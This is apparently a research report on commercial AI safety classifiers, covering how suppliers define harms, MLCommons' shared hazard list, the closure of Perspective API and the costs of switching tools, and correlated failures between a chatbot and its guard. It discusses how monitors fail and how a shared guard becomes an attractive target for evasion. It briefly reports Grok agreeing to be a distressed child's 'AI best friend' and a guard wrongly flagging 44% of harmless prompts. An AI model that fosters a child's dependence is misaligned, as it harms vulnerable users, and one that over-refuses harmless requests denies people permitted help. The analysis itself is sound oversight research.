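| Harm | Self-interest predicts | Convenience predicts | What the four suppliers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | Listed | Listed | All cover it |
| Defamation | Listed | Left out, because it requires facts about a person | Meta lists it |
| Copyright infringement | Listed | Left out, because it requires comparison with existing works | Meta lists it; Microsoft has a separate detector |
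| Emotional reliance that grows over weeks | Left out | Left out | None covers it |
| A chatbot calling itself a child's best friend | Left out | Listed, because one message shows it | None covers it |
| Obvious flattery | Left out | Listed, because one exchange shows it | None covers it |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Left out | Left out, because it requires the user's instructions and the agent's actions | Microsoft has a separate detector |
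| A child saying plainly that an adult hits her | No clear prediction | Listed, because one message shows it | None covers it |

The inclusion of defamation in Llama Guard's list of harms is some evidence that Meta acted out of self-interest. The category covers false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation, and a guard model often can't tell from the text whether a statement is false. But Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also have reason to fear lawsuits, and they leave defamation off their lists. Including it doesn't prove that Meta was protecting itself, since defamation hurts the person defamed and developers want protection from lawsuits too.

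In the AILuminate benchmark, medical, legal and financial advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and raters shouldn't judge whether the advice is accurate (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Dangerous medical advice can therefore pass this category with a warning, while sound advice without one fails. Disclaimers are easy to spot and also protect the seller, so either reason could explain the rule. For defamation, however, raters do have to decide whether a statement is verifiably false. Legal risk seems to have helped shape the benchmark, since it requires a check for truth when a third party might sue but not when a patient might be misled. The most innocent explanation for the difference is that checking medical advice takes a doctor, while a web search may be enough to check a claim about a politician.

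Emotional reliance is the best evidence that sellers avoid naming harms from their own designs. Reliance that builds slowly can't show whether sellers are avoiding the harm or their tools are unable to detect it, because Llama Guard's standard prompt has it judge only the last message in a conversation. But some cases are visible in a single message. In one of Egal and Taskin's conversations, a distressed child asked for a best friend, and Grok agreed to be the child's "AI best friend".

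Researchers' own lists do cover this harm. The child-safety benchmarks KORA and CAREBench both include emotional dependence. WildGuard, a research guard model, also has a category for mental health and "over-reliance" crises, though without a published definition. Like Llama Guard, WildGuard reads a prompt and sometimes a response, so that format doesn't prevent a supplier from including reliance.

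Suppliers may still have innocent reasons for leaving out a category for reliance on chatbots. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists online marketplaces and game chat rooms among the places where developers use the service, and many of these have no chatbot for users to rely on. Some adults also want a companion chatbot, so a general-purpose filter that flagged declarations of friendship would produce false alarms. Neither point explains why suppliers don't offer reliance as an optional category for products aimed at children.

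The lack of a flattery category in the labs' tools is weaker evidence that commercial interests shape their definition of safety. The research lists in the audit have no category named for flattery either, and the researchers who wrote them have no product to protect.

Microsoft's treatment of agents is evidence against the simplest version of the self-interest explanation. Microsoft's page says its service recognises four categories, but the table beneath includes a fifth, Task Adherence, which detects when an agent uses a tool in a way that doesn't match the user's request. Under either explanation, we would expect Microsoft not to mention this problem. Microsoft may have mentioned it because customers won't buy agents they can't trust, which would mean that a seller names a design flaw when fixing it helps sales.

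The other suppliers' tools cover agents more narrowly. Llama Guard's code-interpreter category gives denial-of-service attacks and escapes from a sealed computing environment as examples. These threaten the computer that runs the code, not a customer whose agent orders the wrong medicine. OpenAI's moderation checks what an agent sends to its tools and what it gets back, but only for the 13 kinds of harmful content, so it wouldn't flag an unwanted purchase.

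KORA, which more than 30 independent child-safety specialists helped to develop, also lacks a category for abuse disclosures. Its category for domestic harm and neglect governs only what the model may say about homes where these occur. A shared habit of judging content therefore explains the omission better than commercial self-interest does.

Convenience explains most of what the short lists leave out, and legal risk probably explains some of what the longest list adds. The evidence that labs avoid naming harms from their own designs comes mainly from emotional reliance, and it is suggestive but limited.

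### How one consortium's list spreads

Llama Guard's list is the longest of the four partly because Meta drew on work by MLCommons. MLCommons began by measuring the speed of AI hardware and formed a safety working group at the end of 2023, according to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024). The first full version of its benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 hazards. Ten are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation and hate. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on context and can be left out for products where they pose no hazard.

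Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on an earlier MLCommons list of 13 hazards and added a 14th category, for code interpreters. Llama Guard 4 kept the same basis, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page for the model. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes all 14 as MLCommons categories, so a developer reading it would credit the consortium with Meta's addition.

The copies also differ in substance. AILuminate now includes elections under specialised advice, while Llama Guard still has a separate elections category. AILuminate accepts medical advice with a disclaimer, but Llama Guard's written definition makes no such exception. A chatbot that adds a disclaimer to every medical answer could score well on AILuminate and still have its answers flagged by Llama Guard.

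Other developers build the list into their own tools. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller classifiers that imitate it and can run on ordinary processors. They merged AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories and widened two of those categories to include leaks of confidential company information and further kinds of harmful advice. Their classifiers therefore inherit much of MLCommons' list and many of Meta's judgments about what falls under it.

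In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) also used the 12 categories to write 8,270 harmful prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. They note that many organisations still use their own definitions, so the list is influential but far from universal. It may also become part of formal standards. MLCommons reports that two standards cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, and it is helping to draft another on what makes a good benchmark.

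Technology companies play a large part in running MLCommons, a member-funded non-profit under the section of US tax law that covers business associations. MLCommons' *Leadership* lists nine board members, seven of them from technology companies, including Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA. The other two are a Harvard academic and the head of MLCommons' speed benchmarks. The consortium's president, Peter Mattson, works at Google and co-chairs the safety working group with an academic from Eindhoven, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*.

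MLCommons said in 2024 that Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm paid for the group's initial work. Its list of contributors from that time includes Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, universities and research groups, but no child-protection charity.

Academics, individuals and small startups can join the group without paying, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, and members of a Stanford mental-health laboratory co-wrote the AILuminate paper. The working group chose its hazards by consensus, which should stop any one company from dictating the list. Consensus could also make it hard to add a category that a large member dislikes, though there is no public evidence that any member has blocked one. A chip company can also spare the time to take part every week more easily than a charity can.

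In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson of MLCommons called the benchmark's scope "near-term, practical, business value oriented". MLCommons also says that because the benchmark sends one prompt and judges one response, it excludes harms such as bias that emerge only over longer or repeated interactions.

The group's later work partly tests that reason. MLCommons (2025) met with 34 organisations to discuss how to test agents that can place orders or issue refunds, and it now has teams for agents, security, and media other than text. So it has moved beyond single messages where businesses need it to. Ghosh and colleagues plan to test longer conversations in future versions. If emotional reliance is still left out once those tests exist, convenience will no longer explain why.

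A shared list lets buyers compare models by the same definitions and gives regulators and companies a common vocabulary. *SalamahBench* could compare the safety of Arabic models across dialects partly because every version of a prompt had the same category. Publishing the definitions also lets people criticize them, and Egal and Taskin could not have done their audit otherwise.

The list was meant as a minimum, and some companies were expected to be stricter. AILuminate's grades are easy to misread. "Good" means that a system gave between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as a reference system. A school that takes the grade to mean "safe for pupils" would be relying on a comparison with the reference system that covers 12 hazards and uses conversations one message long.

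### Who changes the defaults

The best reply is that developers don't have to accept a supplier's list. They can write their own rules for a policy-reading guard model or use Microsoft's custom categories. In Llama Guard's documentation, Meta invites them to edit the category descriptions. No lab would stop the homework firm from writing rules for cheating, emotional reliance and disclosures of abuse.

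Developers can also choose a supplier with a different list. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Alibaba that has 28 built-in categories and lets operators redefine them or add new ones without retraining. One category covers academic misconduct, and another covers incitement to "illegal assemblies", which a school might not want applied to an essay about a protest march.

The freedom to write rules helps only firms that use it, and a firm can't write a rule for a harm it hasn't thought of. Microsoft applies its four-category filter by default to many of the models in its catalogue, so a developer who does nothing gets Microsoft's definitions. There appears to be no public count of how many developers change the defaults. Microsoft may also discourage developers from thinking about other harms when it writes that its guardrails ensure that outputs "align with ethical guidelines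 and safety standards", then names hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

One school system seems to have relied heavily on those categories. Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* describes how South Australia's education department tried a chatbot in eight schools. A project member called the filter "a must-have" and said the built-in protections let teachers focus on educational benefits instead of overseeing content. If the teachers did stop watching, nobody was looking for harms outside the four categories. But Microsoft chose this customer to promote its product, and the story doesn't rule out other safeguards.

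Other developers don't treat a supplier's list as complete. Khan Academy supplements OpenAI's flagging technology with its own instructions and human reviewers, and Cruz Filho and colleagues rewrote the MLCommons categories to suit their own product. But customisation doesn't always serve users. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* gives brand protection as one use for custom categories, so a firm could focus on keeping a chatbot from embarrassing the company and leave the gaps that affect children unfixed.

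Suppliers could settle part of the question by publishing the share of customers who never change the default categories or thresholds. A high share would show that the lists have influence, but not that developers think they cover all of safety, since a firm can keep the default filter and address other harms in other ways. Researchers would also have to ask firms which harms they tested for before launch and compare the answers with the supplier's list. If most firms had tested only for harms on that list, they would in practice have adopted the supplier's definition of safety.

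## Dependence on a supplier's tool

A firm that keeps a supplier's default categories builds its product around them. Its thresholds, alert emails and staff habits come to fit the supplier's tool, so replacing it takes work even when the replacement is free. The firm is also exposed to price rises and other changes, but most of its dependence usually comes from the difficulty of switching.

### What leaving involves

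Suppose OpenAI closed its moderation API and the homework firm had to switch to another service. Connecting the chatbot to the new service might take a programmer an afternoon. The firm would also face five less obvious costs:

- It needs new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 from one tool needn't mean the same as 0.8 from another.
- It has to remap its categories. If the new tool merges threats with insults, a rule that alerts an adult only to threats no longer works.
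- It can't compare new results with old ones. If flags double in the month of the switch, the cause could be the pupils or the tool.
- It has to repeat its tests, since the new tool will make different mistakes.
- Its staff know only the old tool. A reviewer who has learned that it overreacts to ghost stories has to start again.

Setting the new tool's threshold so that it flags as many messages as the old one did doesn't ensure that it flags the same messages. If each tool flags 100 messages out of 10,000 and they agree on only 60, the switch will let through 40 messages that the firm used to block and block 40 that it used to allow. Someone has to read those 80 messages to find out which tool was right, and even that won't uncover harmful messages that both tools missed.

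If the whole move takes 60 hours of staff time at $50 an hour, it costs $3,000. That would pay for more than five years of Amazon's content filters at the $45 a month calculated earlier, so a tool's price is a poor guide to how hard it is to leave. A supplier can also exploit the cost of leaving by raising its price. A firm that plans two years ahead would accept an increase of up to $125 a month before moving to a free rival, which is one reason a supplier can later profit from having offered a tool for free.

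Usage totals don't show how much users depend on a tool, because they don't measure how hard the tool would be to replace. A million websites might use a tool that each could replace in an hour, while one school district might have ten years of records that only an obscure tool can extend.

### The end of Perspective API

Many users came to depend on Perspective API, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that has been free since 2017. It scores a comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. It also scores attributes such as threats and insults. Jigsaw (2021) reports that the tool handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

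Jigsaw plans to close Perspective on December 31, 2026. It attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool and a change in its own mission. Jigsaw handled requests for access and larger quotas until February 2026, so existing users had at least ten months to leave. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct migration support, noting only that Perspective has inspired various other tools.

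*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers came to rely on Perspective. (David Hartmann also led the 2024 tests of five moderation services.) Perspective launched in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, when both platforms and academics wanted automatic detection. It was free, eventually covered 18 languages, and returned a numerical score for plain text in about a tenth of a second. Google's name and an early collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, gave it credibility. Researchers then built benchmarks on its scores, so anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

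The team searched three databases, followed up citations and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen were critiques of the tool. The other 223 used it in four ways:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a system to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion | 50 |
| To filter text before training a model | 29 |

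Researchers who only compared Perspective with other systems lose a point of comparison when it closes. The other 140 papers relied on its scores, and after December nobody will be able to apply the same measure to new text. The count is probably too low, since the team couldn't obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to check. It also covers only research, so it doesn't show how the closure will affect publishers.

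The forum software company Discourse recommends thresholds for its Perspective plugin, such as about 0.85 for asking users to reconsider a post and 0.9 for alerting moderators. Those thresholds do not apply to the replacement it recommends, a general AI model that follows written instructions. One forum owner had found a Gemini model inadequate and had no other toxicity tool, but planned to "think about it later". A reply suggested a newer Gemini model, which, like Perspective, is a Google service.

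Categories are also hard to transfer. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026*, a guide from a company that wants Perspective's users, maps toxicity, severe toxicity and insults to a single harassment category. It recommends a threshold of 0.3 to 0.5 for severe toxicity, so a site that used to remove only severe abuse could start removing mild insults. Vettly has an incentive to make the move look simple, but its guides are inconsistent, and another one maps toxicity to hate speech, harassment and threats instead.

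### Whether it was a bad bargain

Users got a valuable service for free. At Amazon's current price, the homework firm would pay $4,320 for eight years of content filters. If it instead used a free service that closed after eight years, and leaving cost $3,000, it would still save $1,320.

Perspective was also better documented than most commercial services. Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds, and large datasets, including one of about 2 million comments used in a public competition. It also published early tests in which Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness makes Perspective's failures easier to find than those of its competitors, so the volume of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse.

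Researchers also had no obviously better tool. On a dataset meant to represent a day on Twitter, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but did better than academic models. A researcher who had avoided Perspective on principle might have gotten less accurate results.

Jigsaw's published documentation had serious gaps, though. It left out the fact that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a threat at the end of a long comment could go unnoticed. Jigsaw also never documented who had labelled the training data, so Hartmann and colleagues, who report that the tool disproportionately flags African-American English, can't say whether the cause lies in the labellers, their instructions or the text itself.

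### Changes without notice

Users who stay with a tool can still face some of the problems of switching, because the supplier may change it. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time but didn't let users choose a version. It announced some changes in an online group and warned that it couldn't announce them all.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences. Researchers give language models the opening words of these sentences to test whether the models produce toxic text. Perspective had scored the collection before September 2020, and the team had Perspective score it again in February 2023.

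The number of openings labelled toxic (scoring above 0.5) fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% fall, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the published counts work out to 46%.

The effect was larger at higher thresholds. About 25,000 full sentences had originally scored at least 0.75, and only 5,228 scored that high in 2023. A forum that automatically removed everything scoring 0.75 or higher would have removed about a fifth as many of these sentences as before, with the same settings.

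Scores for ordinary traffic probably changed less. The collection includes many sentences picked because the old version gave them high scores, and texts picked that way tend to score lower on a different version, just as students chosen for one outstanding exam result tend to do less well on the next.

The team also rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranked models partly by how often they produced toxic text. HELM had been running for only about six months, but rescoring changed 13 models' results and 24 models' ranks. At least 11 models changed rank only because other models' results changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 climbed from 35th place to 23rd when the share of its text rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the text was the same.

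Suppliers have good reason to retrain a classifier, because people invent new slurs and coded insults that an old version will miss. The 2023 version may also have corrected false alarms, since the fall in scores doesn't show which version was more accurate. Users needed advance notice and a period when both versions were available.

Some of Perspective's effects will outlast the service. Companies including Google used it to remove toxic text before training their models, and researchers then used it to grade models. If Perspective wrongly flagged a dialect, the filter removed that dialect from the training text, and grading the model with the same tool was unlikely to reveal the loss. Switching to a different grader wouldn't restore the missing text to models already trained.

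### If the supplier vanished overnight

The table shows what the homework firm would face under four arrangements if the supplier of its moderation tool suddenly disappeared, along with its servers and staff. In the last two, the firm runs the model on its own machines.

| Cost | Hosted, free | Hosted, paid, with a contract | Open weights | Open weights and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Immediate | Immediate, though the firm may be owed money | None | None |
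| New thresholds and categories | At once | At once | When the firm replaces the model | When it retrains or replaces the model |
| Comparison with past results | Lost | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Renewed testing | At once | At once | Regularly, to detect ageing | Regularly, and after any retraining |
| Staff knowledge | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept, but retraining takes new skills |
| Future updates | From the next supplier | From the next supplier | None | The firm can make its own |

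A contract does little for the firm if its supplier has gone out of business, because it can't keep the supplier's servers running. It is more useful when the supplier stays in business and retires one product. Groq, which hosts open-weights models, lists the models it has withdrawn in *Model Deprecation*. When it retired four general models in July and August 2026, it exempted enterprise customers who had committed to a certain level of spending.

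Groq's free and small customers have had to move quickly. In May 2025, the company gave them four weeks to switch from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4. In February 2026, it gave them 23 days to replace Llama Guard 4 with gpt-oss-safeguard. A customer who followed both recommendations would have used three guards within ten months. The second switch also meant moving from a model with a fixed list of 14 categories to one that needs a written policy.

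Because Llama Guard has open weights, those customers could run the same files on their own hardware or find another host, and keep their categories and past results. Perspective's users can't do this because Jigsaw never released the weights of the model behind the service. Even with an open-weights model, a firm that rents it and hasn't downloaded the files in advance could have to search for a copy and a suitable machine on the day its host closes.

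### Downloaded models grow old

A firm that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier withdraws it, but the supplier may still stop updating it. Meta released Llama Guard 4 on April 29, 2025, and doesn't appear to have released a newer version or announced an end to support.

Meta's attention seems to have moved elsewhere. In April 2026, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that current Llama models would remain available but didn't say whether there would be new ones. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weights model since Llama 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026). The safety advice in Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* strongly recommends adding guardrails but doesn't name one. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published in October, describes additional safety training for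 the model but no new guard to go with it. Developers can still use Llama Guard 4, but they would be unwise to plan on a successor.

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful messages when the homework firm installs it. Each year, another 10% of harmful messages take new forms, such as fresh slang, and the guard catches only 40% of those. After three years, it catches 75% overall. For every 100 harmful messages, the firm now sees 75 correct flags instead of 90, and could easily conclude that its pupils have become better behaved. The firm could discover the problem only by testing the guard on recent messages.

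Open-source software around a model can also become outdated. LLM Guard, a library of safety checks unrelated to Meta's Llama Guard, became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a post by Ben on the blog of the software vendor Grepture. Developers can still install it, but its maintainers no longer accept fixes. The licence allows anyone to copy the code and maintain it, but someone has to be willing to do that work.

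Published training data would let a firm repair an ageing guard instead of replacing it. Jigsaw released some of the data behind Perspective through public competitions, and Detoxify, an open classifier trained on that data, will survive Perspective's closure. But Detoxify covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. The homework firm has neither the newly labelled examples nor the expertise in training classifiers that it would need to update Detoxify.

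### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for silent changes is version pinning, which lets a developer keep using a specific version of a tool until they choose to switch. The supplier has to pay to keep old versions running, and the developer is left with the mistakes those versions make. Hartmann and colleagues criticize OpenAI because developers call its moderation service by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind that name may change. OpenAI does give the current version a dated name, which helps developers record what they tested. Even a pinned version becomes unavailable if the supplier removes it from its server.

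A developer can detect unannounced changes to a tool without the supplier's help. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of fixed texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. The homework firm could similarly rescore 200 saved messages every week. If the scores changed, it would know that the tool had changed, rather than what pupils were writing. It would still need human labels to judge whether the change was an improvement.

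A common interface makes it easier to swap tools. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail is a software library that lets a program call many different guards in the same way and get their answers in one format. This mainly saves programming work. According to the library's documentation, *gpt-oss-safeguard* returns a verdict but no score, so a firm that used to send a warning at a score of 0.5 and block at 0.9 would have to redesign that rule if it switched to this guard.

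The firm would have to repeat its tests as well. In results listed on that page, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged 10% of harmless prompts in XSTest and 44% in OR-Bench. Both tests use harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so even similar tests can give very different results for the same guard. The firm would also depend on the interface, whose maintainers could stop work on it, as LLM Guard's did.

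Shared ownership might make abandonment less likely. Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST, 2025) is a non-profit that builds free, open-source safety tools and helps organisations install them. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. At its launch in February 2025, ROOST had raised more than $27 million for its first four years.

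ROOST's founding partners included Google, OpenAI, the chat platform Discord, the games company Roblox and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The others were the Knight Foundation, AI Collaborative, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Project Liberty Institute. Discord's chief legal officer chaired the board. Because it has several partners, ROOST is less exposed than Perspective was to one company's change of plan, but it still relies partly on the companies whose tools it might replace. The launch announcement didn't break down the donations, so it isn't clear how well ROOST could cope if its largest donor left.

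Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should own and govern the measurement tools they use. They propose ten requirements, five technical and five on governance. The last column of the table below gives a likely cost or difficulty for each.

| Requirement | What it asks for | Likely cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version and a record of the data and metrics behind each evaluation | Storing and running old versions |
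| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops working | Testing each use separately |
| Contextuality | Scores that consider the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Handling more personal data |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Paying several people to label each text |
| Multilinguality | Separate results for every language | Labelled tests in each language |
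| Independence | Open-source tools free of any one company and separate from what they evaluate | Finding a host |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling rules | Protecting labellers' privacy; evaders can practise on the model |
| Legitimacy | Definitions written with the people affected, with disagreements preserved | Slow decisions and less tidy scores |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits with published fixes | Paying auditors |
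| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions | Coordinating donors for many years |

The team says no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. It didn't build or test a successor, or estimate what one would cost. The requirements also reflect researchers' priorities. A homework firm could manage without a citable version, but it would benefit from a clear statement that a tool doesn't work for twelve-year-olds.

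Independence is hard to achieve. Hartmann and colleagues suggest MLCommons as a model, although technology companies are prominent among its members. Their better example is Dynabench, a benchmarking platform that began inside Meta. In 2022, Meta handed it over to MLCommons instead of closing it.

They ask Jigsaw to do something similar for Perspective by releasing its model versions and labelling guidelines, and either temporarily funding a successor or handing the project over to one. They think releasing the material would be a very small burden on Jigsaw. They may be underestimating the work, because Jigsaw would have to check who owns the training material and whether it contains personal information. The team has saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check old results and compare new tools with Perspective, but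 not to score new comments.

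## Monoculture and shared failures

Monoculture can occur without dependence on a supplier. If five firms all use the same guard, they may share the same blind spots even if each could replace it in an afternoon. A firm can also be tied to an obscure filter that nobody else uses, which makes it dependent but not part of a monoculture.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model, so products with different guards can still belong to a monoculture. For example, the small classifiers that Cruz Filho and colleagues trained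 to imitate Llama Guard 3 may repeat its mistakes in products that don't contain it.

The use of one guard across many products affects how failures spread through the market. Within a single product, the guard may share a common origin with the model, which affects how much protection it adds.

### Five products with one guard

Suppose five products each miss 10% of harmful messages. If their tools make unrelated mistakes, one harmful message in 100,000 gets past all five, compared with one in ten if they share a single tool. The table shows what happens when someone sends 100,000 harmful messages to every product.

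| Products that miss the message | Five independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| One | 32,805 | 0 |
| Two | 7,290 | 0 |
| Three | 810 | 0 |
| Four | 45 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total misses | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The average is half a miss per message in both cases, so sharing a tool changes only how the misses cluster. A pupil who uses one chatbot faces the same 10% miss rate either way. The clustering matters to people who use several products and to anyone trying to get harmful content past all of them.

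A shared tool also repeats its false alarms across products. If five products use the same tool and it wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages, all five block the same 5%. If they used five independent tools with that error rate, all five would block the same harmless message only once in 3.2 million. A pupil whose chatbot blocks the word "gay" when she writes about her parents could normally try another chatbot. If the others use the same tool, they will block her message too, and she may mistake one tool's error for five separate judgments.

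Bommasani and colleagues call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. They measure this by dividing the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if failures were unrelated. This ratio is 1 for the independent tools in the table and 10,000 for the shared one. The difference wouldn't appear in the products' accuracy figures, because each product misses 10% in both cases.

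Whether a shared tool helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants a message to get through anywhere does better against five independent tools, because 41% of messages get past at least one of them, compared with 10% for the shared tool. But a widely used tool is a more rewarding target for someone who wants to attack many products, because a message that works on one of the five products also works on the other four. With independent tools, it would work on an average of only 0.4 of the other four.

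### What the theory says about safety tools

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when it is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unexpected happens. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate left. A firm can use its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. Under two general conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both used their own evaluators.

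The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, its first choice may differ from the other firm's and still be available. A first choice is better on average than a second choice.

Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, and ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from the correct order. Each firm's own evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The candidates hired are worth an average total of 2.483 when the firms use their own evaluators, and 2.472 when both use the algorithm. Even so, neither firm would gain by switching back alone.

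The loss in this example is under 1%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to moderation. It depends on firms competing for the same candidates, whereas other chatbots can still accept a message that one chatbot blocks. Only the theory's simpler concerns apply to safety tools, namely that products may share a weakness and that every product may reject the same people.

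Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. They trained models to predict facts such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same people's records and others on separate samples of the same population. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often, although both groups had almost the same error rates.

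Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects on how much failures overlapped. In image tests, models built on a shared base had less overlap in their failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In text tests, the overlap was greatest when the researchers left the base unchanged and added only a simple classifier. Two guards built on the same base might therefore fail differently if their makers retrain them extensively. These experiments used much smaller models than today's and didn't include guards, so they are weak evidence about any particular pair of guards.

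### A model and guard from the same family

When a product has both a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a guard, harmful content gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share p of harmful messages, the share that both miss is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The first term is the joint miss rate for unrelated misses, and the second is the extra risk from misses that tend to occur together. The table shows the results when each misses 10%.

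| Correlation, r | Missed by both | Guard's miss rate on messages the model missed | Harmful messages that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% | 5,500 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 10,000 |

Without a guard, 10,000 harmful messages would get through. When the correlation between the model's failures and the guard's is 0.5, a guard that catches 90% of all harmful messages stops only 45% of those the model misses. A developer who looks only at the guard's benchmark score would expect twice as much extra protection as the product gets.

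When a model and its guard miss harmful messages at different rates, even a moderate correlation between their misses can mean that the guard adds no protection. If the model misses 5% of harmful messages and the guard misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.46. At that level, the guard misses everything that the model misses.

A product's chatbot and its safety check could easily come from the same model family. For example, a firm could run gpt-oss-120b as its chatbot and guard it with gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which was built directly from it. OpenAI's free moderation model, omni-moderation, is based on GPT-4o, which also ran FoloToy's Kumma teddy bear. If FoloToy had used omni-moderation to check the bear's answers, the check could have been more likely to miss the same problems as the chatbot. That doesn't show that it would have missed the answers PIRG found.

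Buying a guard from another company doesn't guarantee independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists several things two AI systems can share, including training data, an underlying model, training methods and the software around them. A second supplier may use a different model and training method but train on much of the same public text. The paper is about AI systems that write, defend and test software. Its claim that systems with a common origin fail together in all three roles is a hypothesis still to be tested.

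Unrelated tools can also fail together because some messages are hard for any tool to judge. Two tools that have nothing in common might both miss a threat written as a private joke. Replacing one of them with another tool wouldn't remove this source of correlated failures.

### How much AI models' errors overlap

The largest studies of shared errors tested general-purpose models on exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, versus about 13% by chance.

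Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. If guards follow the same pattern, developers who all choose the most accurate guards could have similar failures even if they use different suppliers.

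But the 60% figure doesn't correspond to r in the formula above. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a guard judging a harmful message can be wrong only by calling it safe. Two guards that both miss the message therefore always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they miss the same messages.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Across 130 models, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

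The team also had nine models judge answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. This suggests that a guard could be too lenient towards a model from its own family, but judging whether an exam answer is correct differs from judging whether an answer is harmful.

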